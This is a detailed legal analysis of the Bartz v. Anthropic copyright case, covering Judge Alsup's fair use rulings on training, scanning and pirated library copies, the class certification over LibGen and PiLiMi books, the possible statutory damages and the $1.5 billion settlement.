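The two results are compatible because Anthropic didn't lend its scans to anyone, but the reasoning is harder to reconcile. The Second Circuit wrote that digitising a printed book is "not transformative" because it changes only the physical object that carries the work. It cited the appeals decision in *Texaco*, which Alsup used to support the opposite conclusion. It also called turning a novel into an ebook a standard example of a derivative work, while Alsup held that a scan is not a derivative work because it adds no original content.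 A future plaintiff who sued over more than reproduction could press this point harder.

The Second Circuit also considered market harm to a book in any format. It treated the publishers' right to issue ebooks as worth protecting in itself, even though some publishers charged libraries more for an ebook licence than for a printed copy. This comes close to protecting the separate digital price that Alsup said the authors could not insist on.

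Destroying the paper copies might not have persuaded the New York judges either. *Hachette* quotes an earlier decision against ReDigi, a company that let people resell music files they had bought. ReDigi deleted the seller's file after copying it, but as Weil's *Second Circuit Shuts Down Resale of Digital Music Files* explains, the court held that deleting the original did not undo the unauthorised reproduction. Judge Leval (2018), whose remarks on microfilm and search Alsup had borrowed, wrote that opinion, *Capitol Records, LLC v. Redigi Inc*. But ReDigi ran a market that competed with the record companies, and Anthropic was not reselling its scans.

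Alsup, sitting in California, had to follow the Ninth Circuit but not either New York decision. In *Disney Enterprises v. VidAngel* (Hurwitz, 2017), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order stopping VidAngel, a company that bought film discs, copied them and streamed versions with objectionable scenes removed. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Disney v. VidAngel* (2017), the court observed that earlier cases had unanimously rejected space-shifting as fair use. Copyhype adds that the court also rejected VidAngel's argument that the first sale doctrine entitled it to copy discs it had bought.

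Lawyers disagree about how far that decision goes. Snell & Wilmer's *Ninth Circuit Construes Family Movie Act and Affirms Injunction Against Streaming Service* (2017) says the court left open whether non-commercial space-shifting could be fair. Project DISCO criticised the court for casting doubt on space-shifting in general when it could have distinguished a commercial streaming service from a consumer copying for personal use. Neither reading settles Anthropic's case, because the company was commercial but did not distribute its copies.

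The Copyright Alliance's *AI Developers' Trail of Book Destruction* accuses Alsup of ignoring contrary precedents, including *Napster*. He did discuss *Napster*, but his order does not mention *VidAngel*, *ReDigi* or *Hachette*. An appeals court would probably have asked him to explain at least the omission of *VidAngel*. The question never reached an appeals court because he refused to certify a class for the scanned books and Anthropic later settled.

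### What did buying a used book change?

An author normally earns a royalty when a shop sells a new copy of a book, but not when someone resells it. Anthropic pirated Bartz's *The Herd* and later bought and scanned a printed copy. If that copy was second-hand, Bartz earned no more from the purchase than from the downloads. The scan was still fair use, but Anthropic faced a trial over the downloads.

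Anthropic argued that it could have bought used books without paying the authors, so it would not necessarily have owed them money for the pirated library. Alsup replied that Anthropic had not bought used books at the time and had taken pirated copies instead.

Someone originally bought each used book new, and the author normally earned a royalty on that sale. When Anthropic bought and destroyed the book, it left one fewer copy for other readers, whereas a pirated download adds a copy that nobody has paid the author for. Buying millions of used books may even lead some readers to buy new copies instead, although Alsup did not rely on any such effect.

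This answer is more convincing for the printed book than for the scanned file. A printed book wears out, and only a few people can use it at once. Hundreds of Anthropic's engineers could open the library's files, and the company could copy the same scan into the training data for one model after another. Anthropic paid the price of a used paperback and got a file that was much more useful. Alsup dealt with that extra value by treating each training copy as a separate fair use. Anyone who thinks he was wrong about training will therefore also think that buying one used copy was not enough, even if the scan itself did no harm.

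### Keeping the paper or sharing the file

A company that scanned its books and kept the paper would have two copies after buying one, so it could not argue that the scan simply replaced the paper, the point Alsup found most persuasive. It could still cite the rulings that allowed Google and people recording television at home to make extra copies. Selling the paper after scanning it would be riskier, because the buyer would have the book and the company would have the file, but the author would have been paid for only one copy.

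TechnoLlama points out that Alsup's reasoning gives companies an incentive to destroy books, though he did not require anyone to do so. The Copyright Alliance objects that some scanners leave books intact, and that Google returned the books it scanned. It also says that other AI developers have copied Anthropic's method since the ruling and are destroying rare books. Guadamuz found no evidence for the claim about rare books. The 404 Media report that prompted much of the public anger in July 2026 described booksellers who suspected that AI companies were causing a rise in bulk orders, but could not confirm it.

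Sataua (2026), in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies*, describes a similar case in which a company called 2077AI asked an antiquarian bookseller in Haarlem to quote for 3,001 titles, mostly recent academic books, with shipping to China. In its email, the company did not mention AI or say what the books were for. An Anthropic spokesperson told Sataua that Anthropic buys books through regular commercial markets and that none of its programmes acquires or destroys rare or antiquarian books.

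Sharing the scans would have hurt Anthropic's defence more than keeping the printed books. If Anthropic had let customers read the scans, it would have been offering a substitute for the authors' books, as the Internet Archive did, and destroying the originals probably would not have helped. The Archive's defence failed even though it lent only one file at a time for each book purchased and charged readers nothing. Anthropic would have been at a further disadvantage because it is a business.

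## The pirated copies kept in Anthropic's library

In his fair use order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Alsup allowed Anthropic to keep the part of its private library that it had built by buying and scanning printed books. Anthropic had not paid for the pirated files, and the only justification it offered for having them was that it had used them to develop Claude. Alsup held that training on some of the books could not justify keeping all of them, because building a library was a separate use.

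### Why each use needed its own excuse

The rule came from *Warhol*, where the Supreme Court said that the same copying may be fair for one purpose but not for another. Alsup took this to mean that a judge must first work out how many uses there were, then assess each one separately. He also read *Warhol* to mean that a judge should look at what someone did with a work, regardless of intent, and should define each use narrowly enough that a fair use doesn't excuse an infringing one.

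Alsup defined each use of the books narrowly, which hurt Anthropic on the library because the strong justification for training did not extend to storing the files and keeping them afterwards. The same approach had already helped the company on training, since he judged what it did with the training copies and not what customers might later write with Claude.

Some copying does involve only one use. Alsup counted a single use in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), a Ninth Circuit case about Google's image search, which made small copies of pictures to direct people to the originals. He counted several in the litigation over Google's book scanning, including helping people search the books, giving print-disabled readers access to them and backing up the libraries' printed copies.

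### Was there really a library?

Alsup relied heavily on what Anthropic did with the files after training. Anthropic had trained on selections from the pirated collections, so some books may never have been used for training. It kept every file, including those it had decided not to use for training or not to use again. "Hundreds of engineers" could open the library, with no internal limits on access, and some made copies for purposes other than training. The company also invested in tools for finding particular books.

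The authors had asked Anthropic what else it had copied from the library. Anthropic replied that the question was too broad if it went beyond training commercially released models. Since Anthropic had to prove fair use, this reply left it with little to rebut the authors' account.

Three weeks after the ruling, Anthropic's lawyers challenged the evidence for a library in their motion for an early appeal (2025). Their best point was that the plan to "store everything forever" came from a 2024 document about buying and scanning books, while Anthropic had downloaded the pirated ones in 2021 and 2022. In the same document, "general purpose" described a model, though Alsup applied the phrase to the library. Turvey, whose testimony included the phrase "research library", joined the company only in 2024 and was talking about purchased books. He had also agreed under questioning that building the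 library was "one and the same" as training models.

Alsup responded in August, in his order refusing to pause the case, without going through these quotations. He pointed out that Anthropic's opening brief had described collecting the books as a step before training, and that the company had told outsiders it was building a research library. The second point has the same weakness as before, because it seems to refer to Turvey's emails to booksellers in 2024.

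So Anthropic was right that some of the quotations are weak evidence of why it downloaded the pirated books. But Alsup didn't need them to reach his conclusion, because Anthropic did not deny that it had kept the files. Anthropic's lawyers explained in its reply brief (2025) that the company trains one model after another, and that if it deleted the books it would have to download and process them again. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Alsup's finding that Anthropic kept copies it had decided never to train on again.

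The lawyers' other explanation was that the filter that helps stop Claude from reciting copyrighted text used the LibGen books, they said. This is a better reason to keep them. In a footnote to his fair use order, Alsup had distinguished training from a plagiarism checker, which has to keep the works it checks against, and Anthropic's filter sounds a lot like one. If the company had proved this explanation at trial, it would have had an argument that Alsup had not yet rejected for keeping the LibGen files. It would still have had to explain why it hadn't bought the books, and the argument would not have covered Books3 or PiLiMi.

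Anthropic also complained that it had never had a chance to answer the library theory because the authors hadn't raised it, but they had raised something close to it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz book authors oppose Anthropic's summary judgment motion on fair use* (2025) reported in April that the authors were treating the downloads as a separate use that could not be fair. Alsup noted that Anthropic itself had described this as an argument about a "standalone act of infringement", and that both sides had cited cases about building libraries. The phrase "general-purpose library" seems to have been his own. Anthropic therefore knew it had to defend the downloads separately, but it had less warning of how Alsup would describe them.

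### The argument that everything was for training

Anthropic's main defence was that it had a single purpose throughout. Its only business is developing language models. No evidence suggested that any employee had read any of the books. Anthropic also could not train on a book as soon as it arrived, because it had to gather the texts, test which were useful, then clean and convert them.

Anthropic cited *Google v. Oracle*, a 2021 case about programming code that Google had copied for its Android phone software. The Supreme Court looked beyond the immediate reason for the copying, which was to let programmers carry out particular tasks, and considered the new products Google was creating. Anthropic wanted Alsup to consider its own ultimate purpose in the same way. The company accepted that lending the books to staff to read would be a separate use, but said this had never happened.

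Alsup thought that Anthropic's own lawyer had undermined this defence at the hearing in May. The lawyer had said that "you can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose" and then take any textbook you want. When Alsup asked about someone who pirates a book in order to review it, the lawyer suggested checking whether the person kept the copy afterwards, enjoyed reading it or had a second purpose. By that test, Anthropic's conduct looks mixed. It kept the copies, but apparently nobody read them for pleasure, and the two sides were arguing about whether it had a second purpose.

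In August, Alsup added that Anthropic's rule would let a company pirate every book it wanted and keep them all indefinitely, as long as it trained a model on part of the collection. He could not reconcile that with the third fair use factor, under which courts consider how much someone took for the purpose they claim.

Anthropic reasonably answered that nobody can tell which books will improve a model without first obtaining and testing them. Judge Chhabria had accepted similar reasoning in the case against Meta. This explains why a company might download more books than it uses, but not why it would keep the ones it rejected.

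### Google's scans and Texaco's journals

Anthropic's strongest precedent was probably the Google Books litigation. At the hearing, Alsup had asked whether the Second Circuit expressly approved Google's original copying, as distinct from its search engine. Anthropic answered that it had in a supplemental brief (2025) filed the next day. The Authors Guild had argued in that case that the scanning needed its own justification. In a related case against HathiTrust, the universities' shared digital library, it had argued that the libraries should have bought digital copies. The Second Circuit ruled against the Guild in both cases, finding that it was fair to make the copies and to use them for search.

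Alsup said the facts of those cases were different. Google had scanned authorised copies from existing libraries, and each scan went directly into a use that was itself fair. Google and the universities also took great care to keep the files secure. Anthropic had no lawful copy to start from, did not train on every book and placed few restrictions on its engineers.

Google's keeping of its scans helps Anthropic less than it seems to, because a search engine needs a book's text for as long as people want to search it, while a model can work without the book file once training is over.

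Alsup preferred to compare Anthropic with Texaco. The oil company had bought scientific journals for its library, and its researchers photocopied articles to keep in their offices and occasionally used a copy in the laboratory. Alsup treated these as three separate uses. Texaco had paid for the library copies, the office copies infringed, and the laboratory copies might have been fair but were rare. He used the case as an example of a company whose research did not excuse all its earlier copying.

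Anthropic said the comparison with Texaco didn't fit, because Texaco's scientists wanted the photocopies to read, which is what journals are for. Alsup was inclined to agree in May, when he said he was "not sure Texaco is on point" because Anthropic had put the books to direct use in training. By June he had changed his mind and called Anthropic's attempt to distinguish Texaco "a fast glide over thin ice". He wrote that Anthropic too had copies it never used for training, and that it kept them after training was over. Unlike the pirated copies Anthropic kept, Texaco's library copies had been bought.

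*Texaco* helps the authors mainly on the question of payment. It does less to explain what Anthropic's unused files were for. A scientist keeps an article in a desk drawer to consult it, but nobody showed that Anthropic's engineers consulted Graeber's or Bartz's books this way. Alsup described the library as a store of texts for "various contingent uses", which leaves the other uses rather vague, and a trial might have clarified them.

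### Copies made along the way

Anthropic also relied on cases about intermediate copies, which are copies that someone makes while producing something else. One was *Sega*, the case about game cartridges. In another, *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), a company repeatedly copied PlayStation software to learn how the console worked. The Ninth Circuit found fair use in both cases. It did so in *Connectix* even though the company may have made more copies than it needed, and Anthropic said Alsup was wrong to object that it hadn't needed every book.

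Alsup answered that, in both cases, the company had started with a copy it had bought and then made others only to learn what compatibility required. The court could approve all the copying together because it all had the same purpose. The *Sega* court had also confirmed that an intermediate copy can infringe even when the final product does not.

The Ninth Circuit had wanted to spare engineers an "artificial hurdle". For instance, an engineer studying a program should be free to restart the computer even though this creates another copy. Alsup did not think this entitled anyone to an "artificial head start", which Anthropic would get if he treated even its first copy of a book as an intermediate one.

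This is a good answer about the first copy. Someone who buys a program and copies it again while studying it has already paid, and Anthropic had not. Alsup is less convincing about deletion. Anthropic said it knew of no authority for holding someone liable merely for failing to destroy a copy after a fair use. Alsup cited *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003), in which a search engine had deleted full-sized pictures after making thumbnails, but Anthropic pointed out that the Ninth Circuit's decision did not depend on the deletion.

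However, Alsup treated the failure to delete the books as evidence of why Anthropic had acquired them, not as the infringement itself. In his view, the company had downloaded them for a permanent library, and the infringement began with the download.

### Bad faith and pirate sites

At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Supreme Court had doubted whether bad faith affects fair use, as Bloomberg Government's *Judge Hints Anthropic's AI Training on Books Is Fair Use* reports. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Court had repeated a remark that copyright is "not a privilege reserved for the well-behaved". Alsup responded that he had "a hard time seeing" how someone could commit what is ordinarily a crime and then escape liability because of a transformative use, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup says he's leaning to accept fair use by Anthropic* (2025).

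Alsup accepted Anthropic's argument that bad faith could not decide the issue, because *Warhol* required him to look at what the company had done. Anthropic had let him assume, for the purposes of its motion, that it had acted in bad faith. He used its messages about avoiding a "slog" only as evidence of what it had done.

The company also argued that the source of a copy is irrelevant, because none of the four factors mentions it. It cited *Perfect 10*, in which the Ninth Circuit found Google's use of images fair even though some came from websites that had posted them without permission. Alsup replied that Google had copied those images incidentally while indexing the whole web. In Anthropic's case, he wrote, "piracy was the point", since the company wanted a library that it could have paid for and later did pay for.

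Anthropic conceded that the source of a copy might matter under the fourth factor if it affected the market for the book, and Alsup found that it did.

### Sales lost "copy for copy"

Alsup wrote that the pirated copies "plainly displaced demand" for the authors' books, "copy for copy". Anthropic's argument that Claude does not replace the books people buy did not address the complaint about the downloads. The authors' nine books were for sale, and Anthropic later bought them all, though it had said that some of the texts it copied were not for sale.

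An expert for Anthropic argued that the effect of one missed purchase was too small to count. But the fourth factor requires a court to consider what would happen if everyone could do the same. Alsup again quoted Anthropic's lawyer, who had said that letting people take any textbook for research would "destroy the academic publishing market". Alsup replaced "academic" with "entire", which overstates the admission. His reasoning holds up without the altered quote, because if anyone who planned a fair use could take books for free, reviewers, researchers and AI companies would have little reason to buy them.

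Lastly, Anthropic argued that it could have obtained the books without paying the authors, either by buying used copies or by borrowing them from a library, as Google did. Alsup dismissed the argument because Anthropic had done neither.

"Copy for copy" is an exaggeration when one library contains several pirated copies of the same title, because Anthropic is unlikely to have bought them all. But the company had to show that its conduct did not harm the market, and it could not do that by describing purchases and loans it never made.

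The other two factors also went against Anthropic. Alsup had already counted the second factor, the nature of the work, against the company for every kind of copy. On the third, the amount copied, he said Anthropic had no right to hold any copy of these books. If its purpose was to collect every book in the world in case some proved useful, he wrote, "almost any unauthorized copying would have been too much".

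### What if Anthropic had deleted the books?

Alsup based his decision on the fact that Anthropic had acquired the books for a permanent library and kept them there. His remarks about piracy were broader and harsher than that decision required. He wrote that someone who copies a textbook from a pirate site "has infringed already, full stop", and he doubted that anyone could justify pirating an available book even to use it at once and delete it. His decision did not depend on either remark. Sookman (2025), in *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use*, likewise notes that the court did not rule on whether downloading pirated works for training could be fair.

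That leaves open the case of a company that downloads a book, trains on it and deletes it. The company would have a better argument than Anthropic under the first factor, because it used the copy only for training, and under the third, because it kept nothing it didn't need. The fourth factor would still be a problem, because a pirated copy can replace a sale even if the company later deletes it. The company would also have to persuade a court that piracy was reasonably necessary when the book was for sale.

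A fair use defense might be stronger for a work that nobody could buy or borrow. Alsup distinguished Anthropic's case from one about the group NXIVM, in which critics had used parts of a training manual available only to trainees who signed confidentiality agreements.

Deleting the books would also have drawbacks. Anthropic said that developers may keep raw text to reprocess it as their methods improve, or to compare old methods with new ones. It added that a company that immediately deleted its training data might be accused of destroying evidence. This is a fair concern for a company that expects a lawsuit, but buying the books would avoid it.

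Anthropic worried that Alsup would act on his doubt and rule that piracy was always infringing. The company would then lose even if it disproved the library theory at trial. This was one of its reasons for wanting to appeal before the trial.

### No jury found Anthropic liable

Alsup denied Anthropic summary judgment on its claim that the pirated library copies "must be treated as training copies". He ordered a trial on those copies and the resulting damages. He did not grant summary judgment to the authors, who had not asked for it.

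His reasoning sounded more final than that, because he wrote that no fair use justified the pirated copies. The US Copyright Office's summary presents this as a holding that the pirated library was not fair use. In July, when he allowed the class action, he wrote that his earlier order made clear that Anthropic "is liable" for all the pirated copies. Anthropic disputed this on 4 August, arguing that it should still be able to prove its defence at trial.

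A week later, in an order refusing to pause the case, Alsup agreed that it could, writing that the company would have "every opportunity to perfect its affirmative defense". The jury would find the facts, and he would then decide whether they amounted to fair use. He acknowledged that the jury might vindicate Anthropic completely.

It is hard to know how good a chance this was. Anthropic would have had to show that it downloaded and kept the books only to develop its models, and it would probably have had to finally disclose which ones it had trained on. Even if it had shown this, it would have had to overcome Alsup's doubts about piracy.

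Alsup refused to let Anthropic appeal the fair use decision before trial. Merchant & Gould's *District court refuses to certify fair use decision for early appellate review* dates the refusal to 12 August 2025. The day before, Alsup had explained that he wanted the appeals court to have a full trial record rather than the "self-serving and sanitized declarations" that Anthropic had supplied. About two weeks later, the two sides reached a settlement in principle. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Settlement in Principle* (2025) cancelled a hearing planned for 28 August and gave them until 5 September to ask for preliminary approval. The trial, due to begin on 1 December, did not take place.

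### One book, three results

Graeber's *The Good Nurse* is a true story of murder in medicine. Anthropic had five pirated copies from Books3 and LibGen, and later bought the book in print and scanned it. The authors said Anthropic had used each of their books to train a commercially released Claude model. Alsup found only that at least one book by each author had gone through every stage, and did not say which of Graeber's two books had. If the authors were right about *The Good Nurse*, the rulings apply to it as follows.

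To train a model on the book, engineers copied it into a training set, cleaned the text and converted it into tokens. The finished model may also have contained a compressed copy. All these copies were fair use, so Graeber could not demand a fee for them. The scan was fair use too, because it replaced a printed book that Anthropic had paid for and then destroyed.

Anthropic still faced a trial only over the five pirated files. Neither training on the book nor buying it later excused those copies, although a jury might have considered the purchase when setting the award. If Anthropic had instead bought a second-hand copy in 2021, scanned it and trained on the scan, Graeber would have had no claim over that copying under Alsup's reasoning.

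Alsup's findings for the three kinds of copy were:

| | Training copies | Scanned purchases | Pirated library copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Favours fair use: training models to write new text | Strongly favours fair use: the file replaced the paper | Against: a permanent library that Anthropic could have paid for |
| **Nature of the work** | Against: chosen for the quality of the writing | Slightly against | Against |
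| **Amount copied** | Favours fair use: training reasonably needed many whole books | Favours fair use: changing the format meant copying the whole book | Against: Anthropic had no right to hold any copy |
| **Market effect** | Favours fair use: no infringing text reached the public | Neutral: any lost digital sales were not the authors' to protect | Against: displaced demand "copy for copy" |
| **Result** | Summary judgment for Anthropic | Summary judgment for Anthropic | Summary judgment denied and trial ordered |

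## From seven million downloads to billions in possible damages

When Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated library in June 2025, the case concerned six books by Bartz, Graeber and Johnson. A jury could have awarded at most $900,000 in statutory damages, because the legal maximum was $150,000 per work. On 17 July, Alsup's class certification order in the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the plaintiffs to sue on behalf of other copyright owners too, which raised Anthropic's possible liability to billions of dollars.

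### Who could sue together

Before approving this kind of class action, a judge must find that the issues members share outweigh those that differ among them, and that a single case would work better than separate lawsuits. Anthropic said the case failed this test because a court would have to work out, book by book, what the company had downloaded and who owned it.

The authors proposed one class for owners of pirated books and another for owners of scanned books. They offered two versions of the first, one covering Books3 and one covering LibGen and PiLiMi. Alsup approved only the LibGen and PiLiMi class.

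He called this "the classic case for certification". Anthropic had downloaded the files in bulk, so one jury could hear the evidence about the downloading for every book at once. He also thought that without a class action there would probably be no lawsuit at all, because few authors could afford to sue Anthropic alone. He relied on the Napster litigation, in which Judge Marilyn Patel of the same court had decided in 2005 that copyright owners could sue as a group, even though someone would eventually have to check who owned each work.

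The scanned-books class failed mainly because Alsup had already ruled that both the scanning and the training were fair use. That left only copies that engineers might have made from the scans for other purposes. The authors had some evidence of such copies, but it was too vague, and they had not shown that Anthropic treated all the scanned books alike.

He rejected the Books3 class because the authors had not found a reliable way to identify the books.

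### Catalogues, ISBNs and file hashes

Each row of the catalogue Mann had downloaded from LibGen described one book. He pointed out two of the columns to his colleagues. One gave the ISBN, the number publishers use to identify a particular edition. The other gave an MD5 hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents.

The hash made it possible to check the catalogue against Anthropic's copies, because running the same file through the same program always produces the same string. If the hash of a file on Anthropic's computers matched one in the catalogue, the company had the listed file.

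PiLiMi had a similar catalogue, which still listed the five million books that Anthropic had skipped because it already had them from LibGen. The authors could therefore compare the two catalogues' descriptions of each book. They could also compare these with Anthropic's own database of books to buy.

Ben Zhao, an expert for the authors, proposed a further check. He would split a known copy of a book into sentences, discard any under ten words because common phrases might match by chance, and hash each of the rest. He would then look for the same hashes in Anthropic's files. Matches spread through a whole file would suggest the file was the same book, while a cluster might come from a different book that quoted it. A person could look at the doubtful cases. Zhao had already found the plaintiffs' own books this way.

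An Anthropic employee swore that the company had never relied on the LibGen catalogue to identify particular books. Alsup said the jury could hear that testimony once, for the whole class. Anthropic's expert, Mohit Iyyer, found ten files that contained no book, and some catalogue entries that described the wrong book. But LibGen's users filed only about one complaint for every 400 books, and Alsup took this to suggest an error rate below 1 percent. Complaints are a poor measure, since many people who find a faulty file probably don't report it. Still, Anthropic had all the files and could have produced a better estimate, and Iyyer declined to say whether the rate was above 1 percent.

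Anthropic's own work also undermined its objections. Its staff had needed to identify books to remove duplicates, because training on several copies of a text made a model memorise it and perform worse. They had also needed to identify books to avoid buying the same one twice and to stop Claude from reciting copyrighted text.

Books3 had no separate catalogue, only the names of its 196,640 files. Some gave a title and author, but different editions of a classic can share both and still be separate copyrighted works. One file was called "math". Of the files, 1,284 contained no text, and thousands more were incomplete. Alsup thought someone might yet find a way to identify the books, but the authors had had plenty of time to do so, and he did not want to delay the owners whose books were easier to identify. His decision left out one of the plaintiffs' books, Johnson's *To Be a Friend Is Fatal*,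 because Anthropic had downloaded it only from Books3.

### Who owned the rights?

Anthropic focused on ownership, since an author may have sold different rights to several companies, as with Graeber's *The Good Nurse*. A publisher had the exclusive right to reproduce the book in English and paid him royalties, film companies had bought options, and his own company had licensed Italian and Czech translations. Alsup answered that the class action concerned only the right to reproduce the book. Graeber remained a beneficial owner of that right because he received royalties, and the film and translation deals had not transferred it.

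Anthropic also warned that an author and a publisher might both claim the money for a book, or that a publisher might sue again after the author had been paid. Alsup included both kinds of owner in the class so that the result would bind them all, and he allowed only one recovery per work. Anyone claiming the money would have to swear to their ownership and notify the publisher, the author and anyone else who might have an interest. No one would be paid until 70 days after that notice, and Alsup or a jury would settle any dispute.

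The judge expected few disputes over ownership because authors and publishers "are in business together". He based this prediction on his long experience and had little evidence about the other class members' contracts. He accepted that he might have to cancel the certification if he was wrong. His treatment of ownership was probably the weakest part of his order, although Anthropic had not shown that disputes would be common either.

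Anthropic added that some academics and writers use models like Claude and disagreed with the plaintiffs. Alsup replied that they could leave the class and license their books to Anthropic for free. Authors Alliance (2025), an authors' group, found this inadequate and asked the Ninth Circuit to review the certification. It argued that the prospect of enormous damages would push Anthropic to settle, so the courts would never properly resolve questions affecting millions of authors. An author who left the class could avoid being bound by a settlement, but could not make the two sides continue the case.

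Anthropic's last objection was to the size of the possible award, which at $150,000 for each of five million books would be $750 billion. Alsup said he could not refuse to certify a class on this ground because the Ninth Circuit had held that a judge may not consider whether the total would be enormous compared with the harm. Congress had set the range of awards, and he did not think a company should escape a class action because it had copied so many books.

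### How seven million copies became 482,460 works

The certified class covered far fewer than five million works. Alsup removed Books3, and the law and his definition of a "book" excluded most of what was left.

Duplicates accounted for some of the reduction. Each book also needed an ISBN or an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent, which covers some ebooks and self-published books. The book trade introduced ISBNs in 1970, so this requirement tended to exclude older books that nobody had reissued. The numbers also helped the authors' lawyers find the matching copyright registrations.

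The owner also had to have registered the copyright in time, and there were two deadlines:

- **Within five years of first publication.** A court presumes that a certificate from this period is valid and its facts are correct, so the authors would not have to prove the copyright in each book from scratch.
- **Before Anthropic downloaded the book, or within three months of first publication.** An owner who misses this deadline cannot claim statutory damages for the download.

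A book published in 2019 and registered in 2023 would meet the first deadline but miss the second, because Anthropic's last pirate download was in July 2022.

Registration mattered so much because without it an owner can't claim statutory damages and has to rely on actual losses or the infringer's profits. A textbook publisher and a novelist might have lost quite different amounts, which would have made their claims harder to handle together. Everyone in the class could claim statutory damages, so the same minimum and maximum applied to all of them.

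This left out many people whose books Anthropic had copied. Some small publishers and independent authors never register their books, and foreign authors may own a valid copyright without a US registration. In other cases, a publisher had promised to register a book but didn't. In the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Judge Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that owners of books outside the settlement keep their claims. But those who registered too late cannot claim statutory damages, so a lawsuit would probably cost them far more than they could recover.

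Alsup had made certification conditional on a list of every qualifying book. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, the two law firms for the class, and their experts spent thousands of hours matching data from several sources to compile it, according to the firms' *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026). In September 2025, Justin Nelson of Susman Godfrey put the total at about 465,000 books, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Judge approves $1.5B copyright settlement between AI company Anthropic and authors*. The final Works List had 482,460 entries, each with its own copyright registration number.

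Authors Alliance's *Bartz v Anthropic Settlement Gets Preliminary Approval* (2025) remarks that this sounds like far fewer than seven million. It is about 7 percent of the number of copies, and less than a tenth of the five million different works that Anthropic's lawyers had assumed. Anthropic was allowed to add books that the authors' lawyers had missed. The price was the same for any number up to 500,000, so it could have settled claims for about 17,500 more books at no extra cost. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser argue that because Anthropic added none, the list was probably close to complete. That is a fair inference about books that met the criteria, but most of Anthropic's pirated copies led to no payment.

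### What a jury could have awarded

Because the law sets one award per work, the number of pirated copies does not affect the calculation. Multiplying the statutory amounts by the number of works gives the range of possible awards. The right-hand column uses the earlier estimate from Anthropic's lawyers:

| Award per work | 482,460 works | Five million works |
|---|---|---|
| $200, the minimum for innocent infringement | $96 million | $1 billion |
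| $750, the ordinary minimum | $362 million | $3.75 billion |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion | $150 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion | $750 billion |

The $1.5 billion settlement comes to about $3,109 for each listed work, before fees and costs. This is about a tenth of the ordinary maximum and 2 percent of the maximum for wilful infringement. If five million works had qualified, even the minimum of $750 per work would have cost Anthropic two and a half times as much as the settlement.

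The range is so wide that it is little help in predicting what a jury would have awarded. Mann knew he was downloading pirated books, which would have helped the authors prove wilful infringement and argue for a large award to deter other companies. But a jury can also consider the actual loss, which was small for each book. Alsup wrote in the *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that $750 is the most common award in copyright cases.

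At the approval hearing, Alsup also pointed out that Anthropic could lawfully have bought and scanned a used book for a dollar, and suggested that the damages might therefore have been "$1 or $5 or $10". A jury could not have gone that low if the authors had chosen statutory damages, for which the minimum is $200 even when the infringement is innocent. But a jury might have stayed near the bottom of the range, because Alsup had excused the purchased scans and Anthropic could therefore compare its piracy with a cheap, lawful alternative.

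### Anthropic's attempts to avoid the December trial

The two sides had tried mediation after Alsup allowed settlement talks in May, but failed to agree. The fair use ruling and class certification then made a trial much riskier for Anthropic.

On 14 July, the company asked Alsup to let it appeal the fair use ruling before trial. IPWatchdog's *Anthropic Asks Judge Alsup's Permission to File Interlocutory Appeal* (2025) quotes its warning that a trial "may need to be redone" if an appeals court disagreed with him about the law. Ten days later, Anthropic (2025) asked him to pause the case, saying a trial could bring "business-threatening" damages against it, the smallest of the many companies that had built language models with the same book data.

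On 31 July, Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to review the class certification. Rule 23(f) allows an appeals court to hear such an appeal early but doesn't require it to. One reason the Ninth Circuit recognises for doing so is a "death-knell situation", in which certification puts so much pressure on a defendant that it may settle even if it has a good case. Anthropic told the court that it was under "inordinate pressure" of this kind, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025). It also argued that Alsup had made a clear error and that a copyright class of this size raised unsettled legal questions.

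ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic filed Rule 23(f) petition to appeal Judge Alsup's class certification* (2025) quotes the rule, under which the case continues after a petition unless one of the courts pauses it. Anthropic estimated that the Ninth Circuit usually takes about three months to decide whether to hear such an appeal, and sometimes more than 120 days, so the decision might have come after the 1 December trial date.

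In an 11 August order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Alsup refused to pause the case. Anthropic had suggested he was rushing because he wanted to retire. He acknowledged hoping to stop hearing cases around the end of the year, but said the trial date had not changed since he first set it. He called Anthropic's forecast a "doomsday calculation" that assumed the company would lose badly at every stage, and said that if it did lose big, "what it did wrong was also big".

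That order did not decide the request for an early appeal of the fair use ruling. Merchant & Gould wrote that the judge refused the request the next day, but the authors' lawyers later wrote as though it was still pending when the case settled.

Anthropic went back to the Ninth Circuit on 13 August with an emergency motion to stop the trial preparations. It asked for an answer by 2 September, the earliest date Alsup could order the parties to start notifying class members. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Emergency Appeal to Delay AI Copyright Trial* (2025) reports that Anthropic feared its reputation would suffer if up to seven million people learned they might have a claim against it.

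### Could Anthropic have paid?

A defendant that loses at trial usually has to provide security, often a bond, to delay paying while it appeals. Anthropic said it might not be able to get a large enough bond, in which case it would have had to pay before an appeals court could correct any mistake.

According to PPC Land's *Anthropic appeals largest copyright class action certification*, the company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said Anthropic had raised about $15 billion and expected to lose money in 2025 on revenue of at most $5 billion. He thought it very unlikely that the company could obtain the bond. Law360 reported that Anthropic told the Ninth Circuit the damages could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

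The authors answered that they had agreed to cap the bond at $5 billion, as Mealey's reported in *Class Responds To Anthropic, Amici's Attempt At Immediate Appeal* (2025). That weakened Anthropic's claim that it could not afford to appeal. But the cap applied only to the bond, so Anthropic would still have owed the full award if it lost the appeal.

Alsup was right that the highest estimates depended on everything going wrong for Anthropic, and the Works List later showed that five million works was far too many. But even with 482,460 works, an award of about $31,000 each, about a fifth of the maximum for wilful infringement, would have equalled all the money the company had raised. Anthropic therefore had good reason to settle even if it didn't expect the worst verdict.

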